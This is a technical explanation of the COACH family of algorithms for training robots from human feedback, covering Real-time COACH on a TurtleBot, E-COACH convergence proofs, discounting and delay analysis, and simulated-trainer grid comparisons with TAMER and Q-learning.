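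## Training a wheeled robot in real time

The COACH update rule pairs each signal with the action it rates. This is easy when a simulated dog waits for a rating after every step, but the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chooses an action every 33 milliseconds, while people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. When the trainer presses "good", the action being rated is already between 6 and 24 decisions old. Wang attributes the lag to the time the trainer needs to see the movement, work out where it ended and decide how to rate it, plus the time the signal takes to travel.

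Real-time COACH is the version of the method for training a robot as it moves. It sums the trainer's button presses, assumes they come after a fixed delay, and keeps several eligibility traces, which let one press affect many past actions.

### The algorithm, line by line

The programmer supplies a starting policy, a step size α, an assumed delay d and a set of decay rates λ. The algorithm then repeats four operations at every step t:

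1. Draw an action from the current policy and carry it out.
2. Add up the trainer's presses since the last step to get the signal f, and read which decay rate the trainer has selected.
3. Shrink every trace by its own decay rate, then add the gradient for the action taken d steps ago.
4. Change the policy parameters along the selected trace, in proportion to f.

In symbols, the last two operations are:

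$$e_{\lambda'} \leftarrow \lambda' e_{\lambda'} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}) \;\text{ for every } \lambda', \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e_{\lambda}$$

Suppose d = 6 and λ = 0.95, and the trainer presses "good" at step 100. Action 94 gets full credit, action 93 gets 95 per cent and action 84 gets about 60 per cent. Actions 95 to 100 get none, because the algorithm assumes the trainer hasn't had time to react to them. The traces keep updating while the trainer is silent, so they are up to date at the next press.

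Summing the presses lets a trainer with only a few buttons give a signal of any size. The steps are so short that two presses rarely fall in the same step, but each press triggers its own update along nearly the same trace, so their effects still add up.

The algorithm keeps several traces because a trainer sometimes wants to judge the last half-second and sometimes a whole manoeuvre. The trainer can select a trace with a separate control, or each button can come with its own. (Deep COACH replaces the continuous trace with replayed windows of experience that end in feedback, as Arumugam and colleagues describe.)

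### Five behaviours, two minutes each

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a Kinect camera. The robot could drive forward, drive backward, rotate either way or do nothing. The trainer held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1, and could also pause training. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, and the +4 button used one with λ = 0.9999. The algorithm assumed a delay of six steps, or 0.198 seconds.

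The researchers built the robot's image features by hand, so it didn't have to learn them. The features tracked the colours of the two objects in the tasks, a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. For each colour, the software divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid and added up how much of the colour each cell contained. It then capped the totals at three different levels, which gave a rough indication of distance, and took the maximum over overlapping strips of the grid. If the strips stay within the grid, there are seven, so the policy received 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 numbers. The policy was a softmax in which each action's preference was a weighted sum of these numbers plus a small term for when neither object was in view. It had only about 215 adjustable parameters, which helps explain why training was so quick.

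| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | Training method | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far, back away when it is near | Direct | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near, turn away when it is far | Direct | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Direct | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Two separate lessons | Learned | Failed |
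| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Ball used as a lure | Learned | Failed |

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes, including a check that it worked. The settings were the same for all five.

MacGlashan and colleagues call the training methods for the last two behaviours *compositional*, because they build each behaviour from simpler ones. For "alternate", the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then taught the same thing with the cylinder. With both objects in the room, the robot drove to one, turned away, saw the other and drove to that, without having to be taught the full cycle.

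For cylinder navigation, the trainer used *lure training*, a method from animal training in which an animal learns to follow an object and is then led by it through a harder task. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived, to reinforce turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

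The only trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked and which features the robot used. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and give no count of attempts or measure of how well the robot performed. Even if the five behaviours were a random sample of tasks, a method that works only 55 per cent of the time would succeed on all five about one time in 20. The study shows that the algorithm can work on a real robot with a noisy camera, which was its stated aim, but we can't infer from it how often the algorithm would work for another trainer. Wang mentions a pilot study in which some enthusiastic trainers gave feedback so often that it could destabilise learning.

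An earlier robot study suggests how much a trainer's experience could matter. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal reported that Knox had used TAMER to teach a robot called Nexi five behaviours, such as approaching an object or turning away from it. The first took 27.3 minutes of active training, and the other four took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each. Before teaching those four, Knox had another half-day of practice and developed a better teaching strategy, and the robot was given an alarm that sounded when it lost track of the object. Without the alarm, training had failed most often because Knox didn't know the robot had lost the object. Knox and colleagues write that work with many trainers is needed to establish how general their findings are, and the same is true of the TurtleBot study.

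The training times don't show that COACH is faster than TAMER. Each of Nexi's actions lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so it made fewer than 200 decisions in its shortest training session. The TurtleBot makes about 3,600 in two minutes.

### How TAMER unlearned "stay"

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained the TurtleBot with TAMER. It learned the three directly trained behaviours but kept forgetting earlier lessons. After the cylinder lesson in "alternate", it had lost part of the ball lesson and drifted off course on its way to the ball. Lure training failed because TAMER spread each press over the actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, about 18 decisions, so a press at the end couldn't reinforce the whole approach.

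The researchers built a simpler scenario to explain the forgetting. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught "stay" with many rapid rewards, then taught "forward" with the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the rapid rewards had trained TAMER to predict 5 points for staying, while it predicted 3 for driving forward. A single reward of 1 is 4 points below the prediction for staying. If the update closes 60 per cent of that gap, the prediction falls to 2.6, and driving forward becomes the better option. TAMER, as Knox and Stone designed it, learns from the difference between predicted and actual feedback, so praise can lower its estimate of the action being praised. COACH doesn't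 compare feedback with a prediction, so any positive signal makes staying more likely.

The scenario was designed to expose a weakness in TAMER, and the weakness is real. The TurtleBot's trainer deliberately varied the size of the feedback and tapered it off, strategies that COACH was built to use. Someone used to training with TAMER might have kept the rewards the same size. The comparison therefore shows that TAMER handles this style of teaching badly, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare if each had a trainer whose teaching suited it.

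### How far back a press reaches

A trace with λ = 0.95 loses half its weight in ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 steps, or about 0.45 seconds. A press of +1 or −1 therefore applies mostly to actions taken in the last second or so before the assumed delay.

The trace for +4 decays very slowly relative to the length of these lessons. Two minutes is about 3,636 steps, and 0.9999 raised to that power is 0.695, so an action from two minutes ago still has about 70 per cent of its original weight. The half-life is nearly four minutes. The published algorithm never resets the traces, so a +4 at the end of a two-minute lesson reinforces the mistakes at the beginning almost as strongly as the success at the end.

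The +4 also produces a very large update. If the gradients are all about the same size and unrelated to one another, the size of a trace is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The fast trace is then about 3.2 times as large as a single gradient, and the slow one about 51 times as large after two minutes. Because the +4 is also a larger signal, it would move the policy more than 60 times as far as a +1, mostly in random directions, which is a good reason to use the button rarely.

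Long traces also contain outdated gradients. The algorithm calculates each gradient when it adds the action to the trace, but the policy keeps changing afterward. A gradient from half a second ago is still nearly right, but one from two minutes ago may no longer fit the current policy.

### What happens when the timing is wrong

When the feedback exactly equals the advantage, crediting it to the wrong action doesn't teach the robot the wrong thing, at least on average.

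Suppose the policy doesn't change between steps j and k, and the trainer's signal about step k is exactly $A^{\pi}(s_k, a_k)$. If the algorithm credits that signal to step j instead, the update is proportional to $\psi_j A^{\pi}(s_k, a_k)$, where $\psi_j = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_j \mid s_j)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step j.

Suppose first that step j came before step k. Once the robot is in state $s_k$, the average advantage of its next action is

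$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_k)\, A^{\pi}(s_k, a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_k)\, Q^{\pi}(s_k, a) - V^{\pi}(s_k) = 0$$

This is zero whatever the robot did at step j, so the product also averages zero. Shah and colleagues use this fact in their convergence proof for a later version of COACH. For the early policy in the three-action example, the calculation is 0.8 × −1.1 + 0.15 × 2.9 + 0.05 × 8.9 = 0.

If step j comes after step k, the signal is already fixed when the robot chooses action j. The gradient then averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the update.

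So a misplaced signal adds noise but no bias. When a press updates a whole trace, only the action that the trainer was judging contributes anything on average. If the true delay is r steps and the algorithm assumes d, that action's weight in the trace is

$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} \lambda^{\,r-d} & \text{if } r \ge d \\ 0 & \text{if } r < d \end{cases}$$

When d is too small, the trace starts with actions that came after the right one, but it still includes the right one further back. When d is too large, the trace starts with actions from before the right one and only goes further into the past, so no decay rate can bring the right action into that update.

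The same reasoning applies to a trainer who judges a stretch of movement, which is more realistic when the robot makes 30 decisions a second. If the signal is the sum of the advantages over the last half-second, each action in the trace receives, on average, its own advantage times its weight, because the other advantages in the sum cancel out.

### Reaction times of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds

The researchers assumed a delay of six steps, which is at the fast end of the range. The table compares this with a delay of 15 steps, in the middle of the range, for λ = 0.95.

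| Reaction time | True delay in steps | Weight with d = 6 | Weight with d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 s | 9 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 15 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.8 s | 24 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

If every delay from 6 to 24 steps is equally likely, the average weight is about 0.66 with d = 6 and 0.42 with d = 15. Ignoring the delay (d = 0) gives 0.48, which is still better than d = 15. Setting d too high discards the fastest signals, whereas setting it too low only weakens every signal a little. Knox and Stone assume, based on published response times, that trainers can't react in less than 0.2 seconds. If they are right, d = 6 discards almost no fast signals.

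A wrong guess probably does less harm in practice than the table suggests. If a robot has been turning left for a second, its action and position were much the same a few steps earlier, so crediting a neighbouring action still teaches it something useful.

The right delay may also depend on the interface. In *GUIDE* (2024), trainers rate an agent continuously by moving a mouse over a window instead of pressing buttons, and the method assumes one constant delay in all its studies. *GUIDE* notes that different studies report inconsistent delay windows, which is another reason to choose a shorter delay when a trace can compensate.

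These results depend on the size of the feedback as well as its sign. Suppose the trainer instead presses +1 for every positive advantage and −1 for every negative one. In the three-action example, the skilled agent takes the best action 80 per cent of the time, so its feedback averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, while the clumsy agent's averages −0.6. Later signals no longer cancel, and the trace passes them back to earlier actions as if they were rewards. That is correct when the trainer is reporting task rewards. But here, with λ = 0.95, an action that leads to a long run of states where the robot is already skilled can collect 0.6 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 11.4 points from feedback on later actions, compared with one point for the action itself.

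The robot could therefore learn to go where it already performs well, whether or not this helps with the task. According to Wang, traces can destabilise learning when feedback equals the sign of the advantage. Wang recommends giving trainers at least two channels, one with λ near zero for frequent comments on single actions and another with a larger λ for occasional comments on a longer history.

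The TurtleBot trainer's feedback fell between the two kinds. A trainer can't express an exact advantage with three buttons, but can bring the average feedback closer to zero by pressing them less often as the robot improves.

### Changing preferences directly

The robot didn't use the exact policy gradient. MacGlashan and colleagues chose an older actor-critic rule that changes the preference for the chosen action directly, because it communicates more quickly which action belongs with which stimulus. For a softmax policy in a single state, when the robot takes action a and receives f, the two rules change the preference h for each action b as follows:

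$$\text{exact: } \Delta h(b) = \alpha f\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[b = a] - \pi(b)\bigr), \qquad \text{variant: } \Delta h(b) = \alpha f\, \mathbf{1}[b = a]$$

The term **1**[b = a] equals 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The exact rule makes only a small change when the robot was already likely to take the action it took. Suppose the robot takes a bad action 99 per cent of the time. Feedback of −1 lowers the preference for that action by 0.01α under the exact rule and by α under the variant. The exact rule compensates with large updates when the robot occasionally takes a better action, but a trainer who has only two minutes may not want to wait for them.

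The variant is faster but less tolerant of the trainer. Subtracting one rule from the other and averaging over the robot's actions gives the difference between them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta h_{\text{variant}}(b)] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta h_{\text{exact}}(b)] = \alpha\, \pi(b) \sum_a \pi(a)\, f(s,a)$$

The sum is the average feedback in the state. If it is zero, as it is for exact advantages, the two rules agree on average. Otherwise the variant adds an extra push in proportion to how often the robot already takes each action. (If all the actions are equally likely, the push raises every preference by the same amount and changes nothing.)

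The difference appears when the trainer is generous. The table gives the average change in each preference, in multiples of α, for the clumsy policy from the three-action example. In the last column, the trainer adds 3 points to every signal.

| Action | Probability | Exact rule, with or without the bonus | Variant, no bonus | Variant, bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.8 | −0.88 | −0.88 | +1.52 |
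| Middling | 0.15 | +0.435 | +0.435 | +0.885 |
| Best | 0.05 | +0.445 | +0.445 | +0.595 |

With the bonus, the variant strengthens the worst action most, because the robot takes it most often. Any bonus above about 2 points does this. The exact rule cancels the bonus as a baseline, but under the variant a generous trainer strengthens whatever the robot already does often, and a disappointed trainer weakens it. Both cases are plausible, since people tend to praise more than they criticise, and the groups in the dog experiment whose dog hadn't improved gave negative feedback on average.

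The variant also loses half of the timing result. The effect of crediting a signal to an earlier action still averages zero, because that depends only on the feedback, but the effect of crediting it to a later action does not, because the gradient of a preference, unlike the gradient of a log probability, need not average zero. With an assumed delay of six steps and a true delay of 15, praise also strengthens whatever the robot usually does in the 0.3 seconds after the praised action. This is harmless if the robot is still making the same movement, but if it has just started to do something else, the trainer reinforces the wrong behavior.

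This departure from the exact gradient may be why lure training worked. Suppose the robot has learned to follow the ball, driving forward with probability 0.99, and the cylinder is now also in view. Under the exact rule, each forward step adds 0.01 to the trace for the link between the cylinder and driving forward, and each other action subtracts 0.99. The average change is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so a +4 on arrival teaches the robot nothing about the cylinder except by chance. Under the variant, every forward step adds 1 and nothing is subtracted. Ten seconds of following the ball adds about 300 to the link, and the +4 then teaches the robot to drive forward when it sees the cylinder.

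The exact advantage wouldn't have been +4 either. A robot that reliably follows the ball is already expected to reach the cylinder, so the advantage of reaching it is close to zero. The trainer was praising a behaviour the robot already performed to link it to a new object.

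## E-COACH: a convergence proof for three kinds of feedback

The TurtleBot's trainer wasn't reporting exact advantages, and other trainers may not think in terms of improvement. They might reward the robot for each result, or mark each move right or wrong. Shah and colleagues at Brown University, including a co-author of the 2017 paper, wanted an algorithm that learns well from any of these kinds of feedback, without knowing in advance which one a trainer will use. They named their version E-COACH, for "episodic COACH", and gave proofs that it converges with reward, policy and advantage feedback.

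Three trainers at the junction, all of whom want the robot to drive straight to the dock, would rate the early robot's actions like this:

| Action | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the dock | 10 | 1 | +8 |
| Detour | −4 on average | 0 | +3 |
| Front door | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The reward trainer rates the detour below the door because the rug deducts points immediately and the dock adds them only a step later. The algorithm has to connect the penalty with the later reward. The policy trainer treats the detour and the door as equally wrong.

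### The algorithm

E-COACH divides training into episodes, each of which runs until the robot reaches the goal or the trainer stops it. It sets the eligibility trace e to zero at the start of an episode and counts the steps t from there. At each step it draws an action from the policy, receives the feedback f and makes two changes:

$$e \leftarrow e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \gamma^t f\, e$$

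Real-time COACH never resets its traces and lets them decay at rate λ. In E-COACH, the trace doesn't decay (λ = 1), so each signal affects every action since the start of the episode equally. E-COACH also adds a factor γ^t, which makes feedback count for less the later it comes in the episode.

E-COACH has no setting for the trainer's reaction time. With advantage feedback it hardly needs one, because the action the trainer was judging stays in the trace at full weight until the episode ends. Only a press after that is lost.

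### Reward feedback

The proof for reward feedback rearranges a sum. Take an episode of three steps, and write ψ for the gradient of each action's log-probability and r for the reward that the trainer reports. Leaving out α, E-COACH makes these three updates:

$$r_0\,\psi_0, \qquad \gamma\, r_1(\psi_0+\psi_1), \qquad \gamma^2 r_2(\psi_0+\psi_1+\psi_2)$$

Grouping the same terms by action gives

$$\psi_0\,(r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2) \;+\; \gamma\,\psi_1\,(r_1+\gamma r_2) \;+\; \gamma^2\psi_2\,r_2$$

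Each bracket is now the discounted reward that followed one action, which on average equals that action's Q. This is the update of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that waits for an episode to finish and then multiplies each action's gradient by the return that came after it. For an episode of any length, the average total is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\psi_t\, Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

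This is the exact policy gradient, including the discounted weight on each state. The discount factor gives less weight to later rewards inside the brackets and to later decisions outside them.

Since E-COACH follows the policy gradient on average, Shah and colleagues conclude that it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point. They also acknowledge that people don't typically give feedback as one-step rewards.

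### Policy feedback

For policy feedback, Shah and colleagues imagine a second task in which the feedback is the reward, with 1 when the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 when it doesn't. An agent that always matches receives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and any mismatch at step k reduces this total by at least γ^k. The target policy is therefore the best policy for the second task, so E-COACH can maximise the feedback as if it were an ordinary reward.

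That argument holds only if the 1s continue forever. If docking ends the episode, the robot can fall into the same loop as the earlier praise-maximising robot, backing away from the dock for 0 and driving forward again for another 1. Next to the dock, backing up has a higher discounted return than docking whenever γ is above about 0.62.

The trainer could avoid this by continuing to give 1s after the robot has docked. Giving −1 for wrong moves would also remove this loop, but not one in which a single wrong move leads to several correct ones.

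Shah and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an imperfect policy can lose on the original task. They measure how far the learned policy is from an optimal one by adding up the differences in action probabilities over all discounted visits to each state. If the total is at most δ, the bound is

$$V^* - V^{\pi} \le W\delta$$

where W is the largest absolute value that any policy can have at the starting state. The bound becomes weak quickly. If the agent picks a wrong action 1 per cent of the time in a task that never ends, the probabilities in each state differ by 0.02 in total. With γ = 0.99 the discounted visits add up to 100, so δ = 2. But no policy can be more than 2W worse than the best one anyway, so the bound tells us nothing.

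The definition of W is also wrong. Suppose the only reward is 10 points for a correct choice after ten moves, with γ = 0.9. The starting state is then worth at most 3.49. An agent that gets the last choice wrong 1 per cent of the time loses about 0.035, but the formula allows a loss of only 0.024. Defining W as the largest action value in any state repairs the proof.

A bigger gap is that the bound assumes the starting policy is already nearly optimal. Shah and colleagues support this assumption with their reward-feedback argument, which only shows convergence to a local optimum or a saddle point. They mention later work on escaping saddle points, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results alone don't imply convergence to the global optimum. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of states in which the gradient and many of the higher derivatives become exponentially small as the chain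 gets longer, which makes it hard to distinguish a bad policy from a good one by its gradient. Their global convergence theorem could fill the gap for a softmax policy with separate parameters for every state and action, but not for one with shared parameters.

### Advantage feedback

With advantage feedback, the bracket for each action contains its own advantage plus the discounted advantages of all later actions. The later advantages average to zero, as in the timing argument for Real-time COACH, leaving only the action's own. Replacing that advantage with Q doesn't change the sum's average, because V is a baseline, so the sum is again the policy gradient.

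The proof uses the same γ for the trainer's judgements and for the algorithm's weights. With reward feedback, this holds automatically because only the algorithm discounts. An advantage, though, already includes the trainer's own discounting, which the programmer doesn't know. If the trainer thinks a minute ahead and the programmer sets γ = 0.9, the update is no longer the exact gradient for either of them.

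### Updates in the middle of an episode

All three derivations treat the policy as fixed during an episode, but E-COACH changes it after every signal. The trace then contains gradients from several policies, and the return that follows an action comes from a policy that is still changing. A single signal at the junction raised the detour's probability by about 8 percentage points, so a few signals can change the policy noticeably within an episode.

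A smaller step size α reduces the problem. Over an episode, the policy changes by an amount proportional to α, so the error this causes in the update is proportional to α². But α may have to be very small, because the trace at time step t can be t + 1 times as large as one gradient. Summing γ^t(t + 1) over all t gives 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

*Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016) handles this kind of problem explicitly for another method that uses traces. Its proof relates the version that updates at every step to one that updates only at the end of the episode. The proof requires shrinking step sizes, episodes whose squared length has a finite average, and a minimum frequency of visits to every state and action. Shah and colleagues give no comparable argument, and their algorithm uses a constant α. A similar argument could probably be adapted to E-COACH.

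A programmer could also avoid the problem by saving the changes and applying them when the episode ends. The proofs would then describe the algorithm's average update correctly, but the trainer wouldn't see any response to a press until the next episode.

Saving up policy changes before applying them doesn't have to slow learning. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2011), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, compared updating at every step with an algorithm that holds the policy fixed while it estimates the gradient. On a small three-state task, the second algorithm found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 100 steps, about ten times faster. They attribute this to its more aggressive use of each gradient estimate, since it searches for the best step size. The result therefore isn't evidence that updating at every step moves the policy in the wrong direction.

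### The case against the original COACH

Shah and colleagues argue that the original COACH converges to the wrong policy under reward feedback because it acts as if the discount factor γ were 1. In their example, the agent starts in the middle of a row of five states. Going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. The left therefore has a value of 4 + 10γ and the right a value of 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH assigns the left a value of 14 and always goes there, even when the trainer cares mostly about the near future.

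COACH doesn't have to act that way, though. With a decaying trace and no assumed delay, its updates over three steps of reward feedback add up to

$$\psi_0\,(r_0+\lambda r_1+\lambda^2 r_2) \;+\; \psi_1\,(r_1+\lambda r_2) \;+\; \psi_2\,r_2$$

Here λ discounts the future rewards inside the brackets. In the five-state example, COACH compares 4 + 10λ with 10. It goes left when λ = 0.95 and right when λ = 0.5, so a programmer who knows γ can set λ = γ to get the correct choice. COACH acts as if γ were 1 only when λ = 1. Shah and colleagues note that λ discounts future rewards, but they don't apply this to their example.

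COACH lacks the factor outside the brackets, which E-COACH supplies with γ^t. The five-state example can't show the effect of omitting this factor, because the choice between left and right comes at step 0, where γ^t is 1.

In a task that never ends, the COACH update under reward feedback also approximates the gradient of a reasonable objective, the *average* reward per step, which weights early and late steps equally. Baxter and colleagues estimate this gradient with the same product of a reward and a decaying trace. The bias of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1 − λ, but its variance grows as 1/(1 − λ)². Raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the bias five times smaller and the variance 25 times larger.

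Shah and colleagues say that COACH also learns a poor policy under policy feedback, "for the same reason". That doesn't follow from their own argument. In that argument, matching the target policy earns the most at every step whatever γ is, so an agent that looks too far ahead would still learn it. If docking ends the episode, COACH with λ = 0 may even do better than E-COACH, because it uses only the current press and gains nothing by backing away from the dock to collect more.

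Shah and colleagues accept COACH under advantage feedback because of the 2017 argument. But that argument assumed that the agent visits states in proportion to their discounted weights, and Shah and colleagues' main objection is that COACH doesn't weight states this way. Under advantage feedback, later advantages average to zero, so λ doesn't affect the average update. COACH's average update then differs from E-COACH's only in lacking the factor γ^t, so the objection applies to advantage feedback as much as to the other kinds.

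### How much harm the missing weight can do

Most policy-gradient software leaves out the same factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked eight algorithms in a popular software library and found that none applied it explicitly. Only one of the eight corresponding papers pointed out the omission.

Nota and Thomas proved that without the factor, the average update need not be the gradient of any function at all. In their example, an agent earns 1 point if it chooses "go on" in two states in succession. A separate parameter controls each choice, and the probabilities of going on are p₁ and p₂. The average updates to the two parameters are

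$$\gamma\, p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_1\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

These two updates are not the gradient of any single function. If they were, the first update would change with the second parameter at the same rate as the second update changes with the first parameter, but the two rates differ by a factor of γ. The agent still learns the right behaviour, because both updates always favour continuing.

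In a second example, which has a bad result, the agent chooses twice between actions A and B, and one parameter sets the probability p of choosing A both times.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first choice | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for the second choice | −2 | +2 |
| Reward that follows the second choice | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing A is best. Suppose a trainer with γ = 0, who looks only at immediate rewards, gives exact advantages. Feedback on the first choice pushes the parameter towards A by 2p(1 − p) on average, and feedback on the second pushes it towards B by 4p(1 − p). COACH adds the two and moves towards B until the agent almost always chooses it. Its first reward is then −1 and its total is −99, both the worst possible. E-COACH gives the second choice a weight of γ¹ = 0 and learns to choose A. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0 for simplicity, but they say similar examples exist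 for long tasks with γ = 0.99 or higher.

The failure depends on the two choices sharing a parameter. If every state has its own parameters, the weight only changes how fast the agent learns in each state, since multiplying an advantage by a positive number doesn't change its sign. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that in that case unweighted updates still reach the best possible value, if the agent follows the exact average update and can start in any state. Unweighted updates may be faster or slower than weighted updates in the long run, depending on the task.

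For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the weighted and unweighted directions by a quantity proportional to 1 − γ. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, gets a similar result by comparing the unweighted update with the gradient of the *undiscounted* total reward. He proves that the update converges to a stationary point of that total if γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks. With reward feedback, a COACH programmer could apply this method by raising λ. With advantage feedback, the relevant γ is the one implicit in the trainer's judgments, so the programmer would have to persuade the trainer to give more and more weight to later rewards.

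### What the weight costs

E-COACH gets its exact gradient by heavily discounting the trainer's feedback late in an episode. The table shows the weight on a button press for a robot that, like the TurtleBot, makes a decision every 33 milliseconds.

| Time into the episode | Step | Weight with γ = 0.99 | Weight with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 seconds | 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 16.5 seconds | 500 | 0.0066 | 0.61 |
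| 2 minutes | 3,636 | practically 0 | 0.026 |

With γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to press "good" about 150 times at step 500 to match one press at the start. In lure training, the decisive +4 came when the robot arrived at the cylinder. If the robot took ten seconds to get there, E-COACH would discount the +4 to about 0.19. The trainer could not see this and might conclude that the robot had stopped responding to feedback.

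The late signals are also noisy. By the estimate used for the TurtleBot's traces, the trace at step 500 is about 22 times as large as a single gradient. With advantage feedback, only one of the 501 gradients in it is useful on average.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested how the weight γ^t affects performance with programmed rewards. They trained simulated robots with and without it, using PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The unweighted version did better in 8 of 12 tasks, even when they scored it on *discounted* reward, which the weighted version is supposed to maximise. They attribute this to late steps helping a neural network learn useful features, which then improve its early decisions too. When they reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, so that the network learned opposite things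 from late and early steps, the weighted version did much better in 10 of 12 tasks.

Teaching a robot to follow a ball is more like the original tasks than the reversed ones. The trainer wants the same behaviour at step 500 as at step 5, and a late button press is as informative as an early one. Human feedback is also much scarcer than programmed reward, so discarding it is a greater loss.

A trainer who uses E-COACH can recover some of the lost feedback by keeping episodes short and starting the robot in a different place each time. Situations that would otherwise come up only late in an episode then sometimes come first, when feedback has its full weight. Varying the starting place also brings training closer to the condition in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, which requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state.

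## Simulated trainers giving three kinds of feedback

A real trainer may give feedback that doesn't fit COACH's assumptions. To test how different learners perform with such feedback, in the 2017 paper MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the person with a program that consistently gives one kind of feedback. Shah and colleagues also used simulated trainers in a similar comparison with E-COACH in 2021.

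### The two grids

The 2017 grid is an enlarged version of the dog's garden, eight columns by five rows. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal is at the other end of the same edge. The agent earns 5 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering any of the six cells between the start and the goal. The best route goes around those cells in nine steps.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the action value Q directly and has no separate policy. All stored numbers start at zero.

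| Learner | Change after feedback f | Choice of action | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | ΔQ(s,a) = α[f + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)] | Highest Q, ties broken at random | α = 0.2, γ = 0.99 |
| TAMER | ΔR(s,a) = αf | Highest R, but random one step in five | α = 0.2 |
| COACH | Δθ = αf ∇log π(a∣s) | Softmax | α = 0.05, λ = 0 |

TAMER usually moves a prediction towards the feedback, but the version here adds each signal to a running total. The missing error term could be a misprint or a simplification, and it matters for one of the results below.

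The program gave reward feedback (the points above), policy feedback or advantage feedback. Policy feedback was +1 for a move that matched an optimal policy, +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a penalty cell and 0 otherwise. For advantage feedback, the program calculated the exact advantage of each move under the learner's current policy.

The 2021 study used a 10 × 10 grid and simpler policy feedback, 1 for a correct move and 0 for a wrong one. It tested E-COACH but not the original COACH, so it can't show whether E-COACH's changes help. The two studies also summarised their results differently:

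| | 2017 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per pairing | 99 | 10 |
| Episodes per run | 100 | 150 |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Measure | Median steps to the goal | Average reward |

The outcomes were as follows:

| Feedback | Learner | 2017 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Q-learning | Learned fastest | Learned |
| Reward | TAMER | Could fail to learn | Failed |
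| Reward | COACH / E-COACH | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 | Learned |
| Policy | Q-learning | Failed | Learned |
| Policy | TAMER | Learned, slightly better than COACH | Learned |
| Policy | COACH / E-COACH | Learned | Learned |
| Advantage | Q-learning | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Learned |
| Advantage | TAMER | Very poor for about 10 episodes; 29% of runs never improved | Struggled |
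| Advantage | COACH / E-COACH | Best of the three | Learned |

### Reward feedback needs a way to pass credit back

With reward feedback, the agent receives no feedback on most of its moves. A learner that connects each signal only with the latest move learns to avoid the penalty cells and to take the last step into the goal, but it learns no preference between directions anywhere else. TAMER works this way by design, and COACH with λ = 0 has the same limitation.

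The other learners pass credit back in different ways. With λ = 0.9, the first move of the nine-step route gets 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 of the credit for reaching the goal. With E-COACH, every move in the episode gets full credit. Q-learning passes credit back through its own value estimates. The first time the agent reaches the goal, the value of the last move rises to 0.2 × 5 = 1. On the next pass, the move before that leads to a cell with a known value, so its own value rises to about 0.2. Values spread back from the goal in this way, and the agent can use them whichever direction it comes from.

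MacGlashan and colleagues ran COACH with λ = 0.9 only as a follow-up, and found that it learned more slowly than Q-learning.

### Policy feedback makes a reward-maximiser loop

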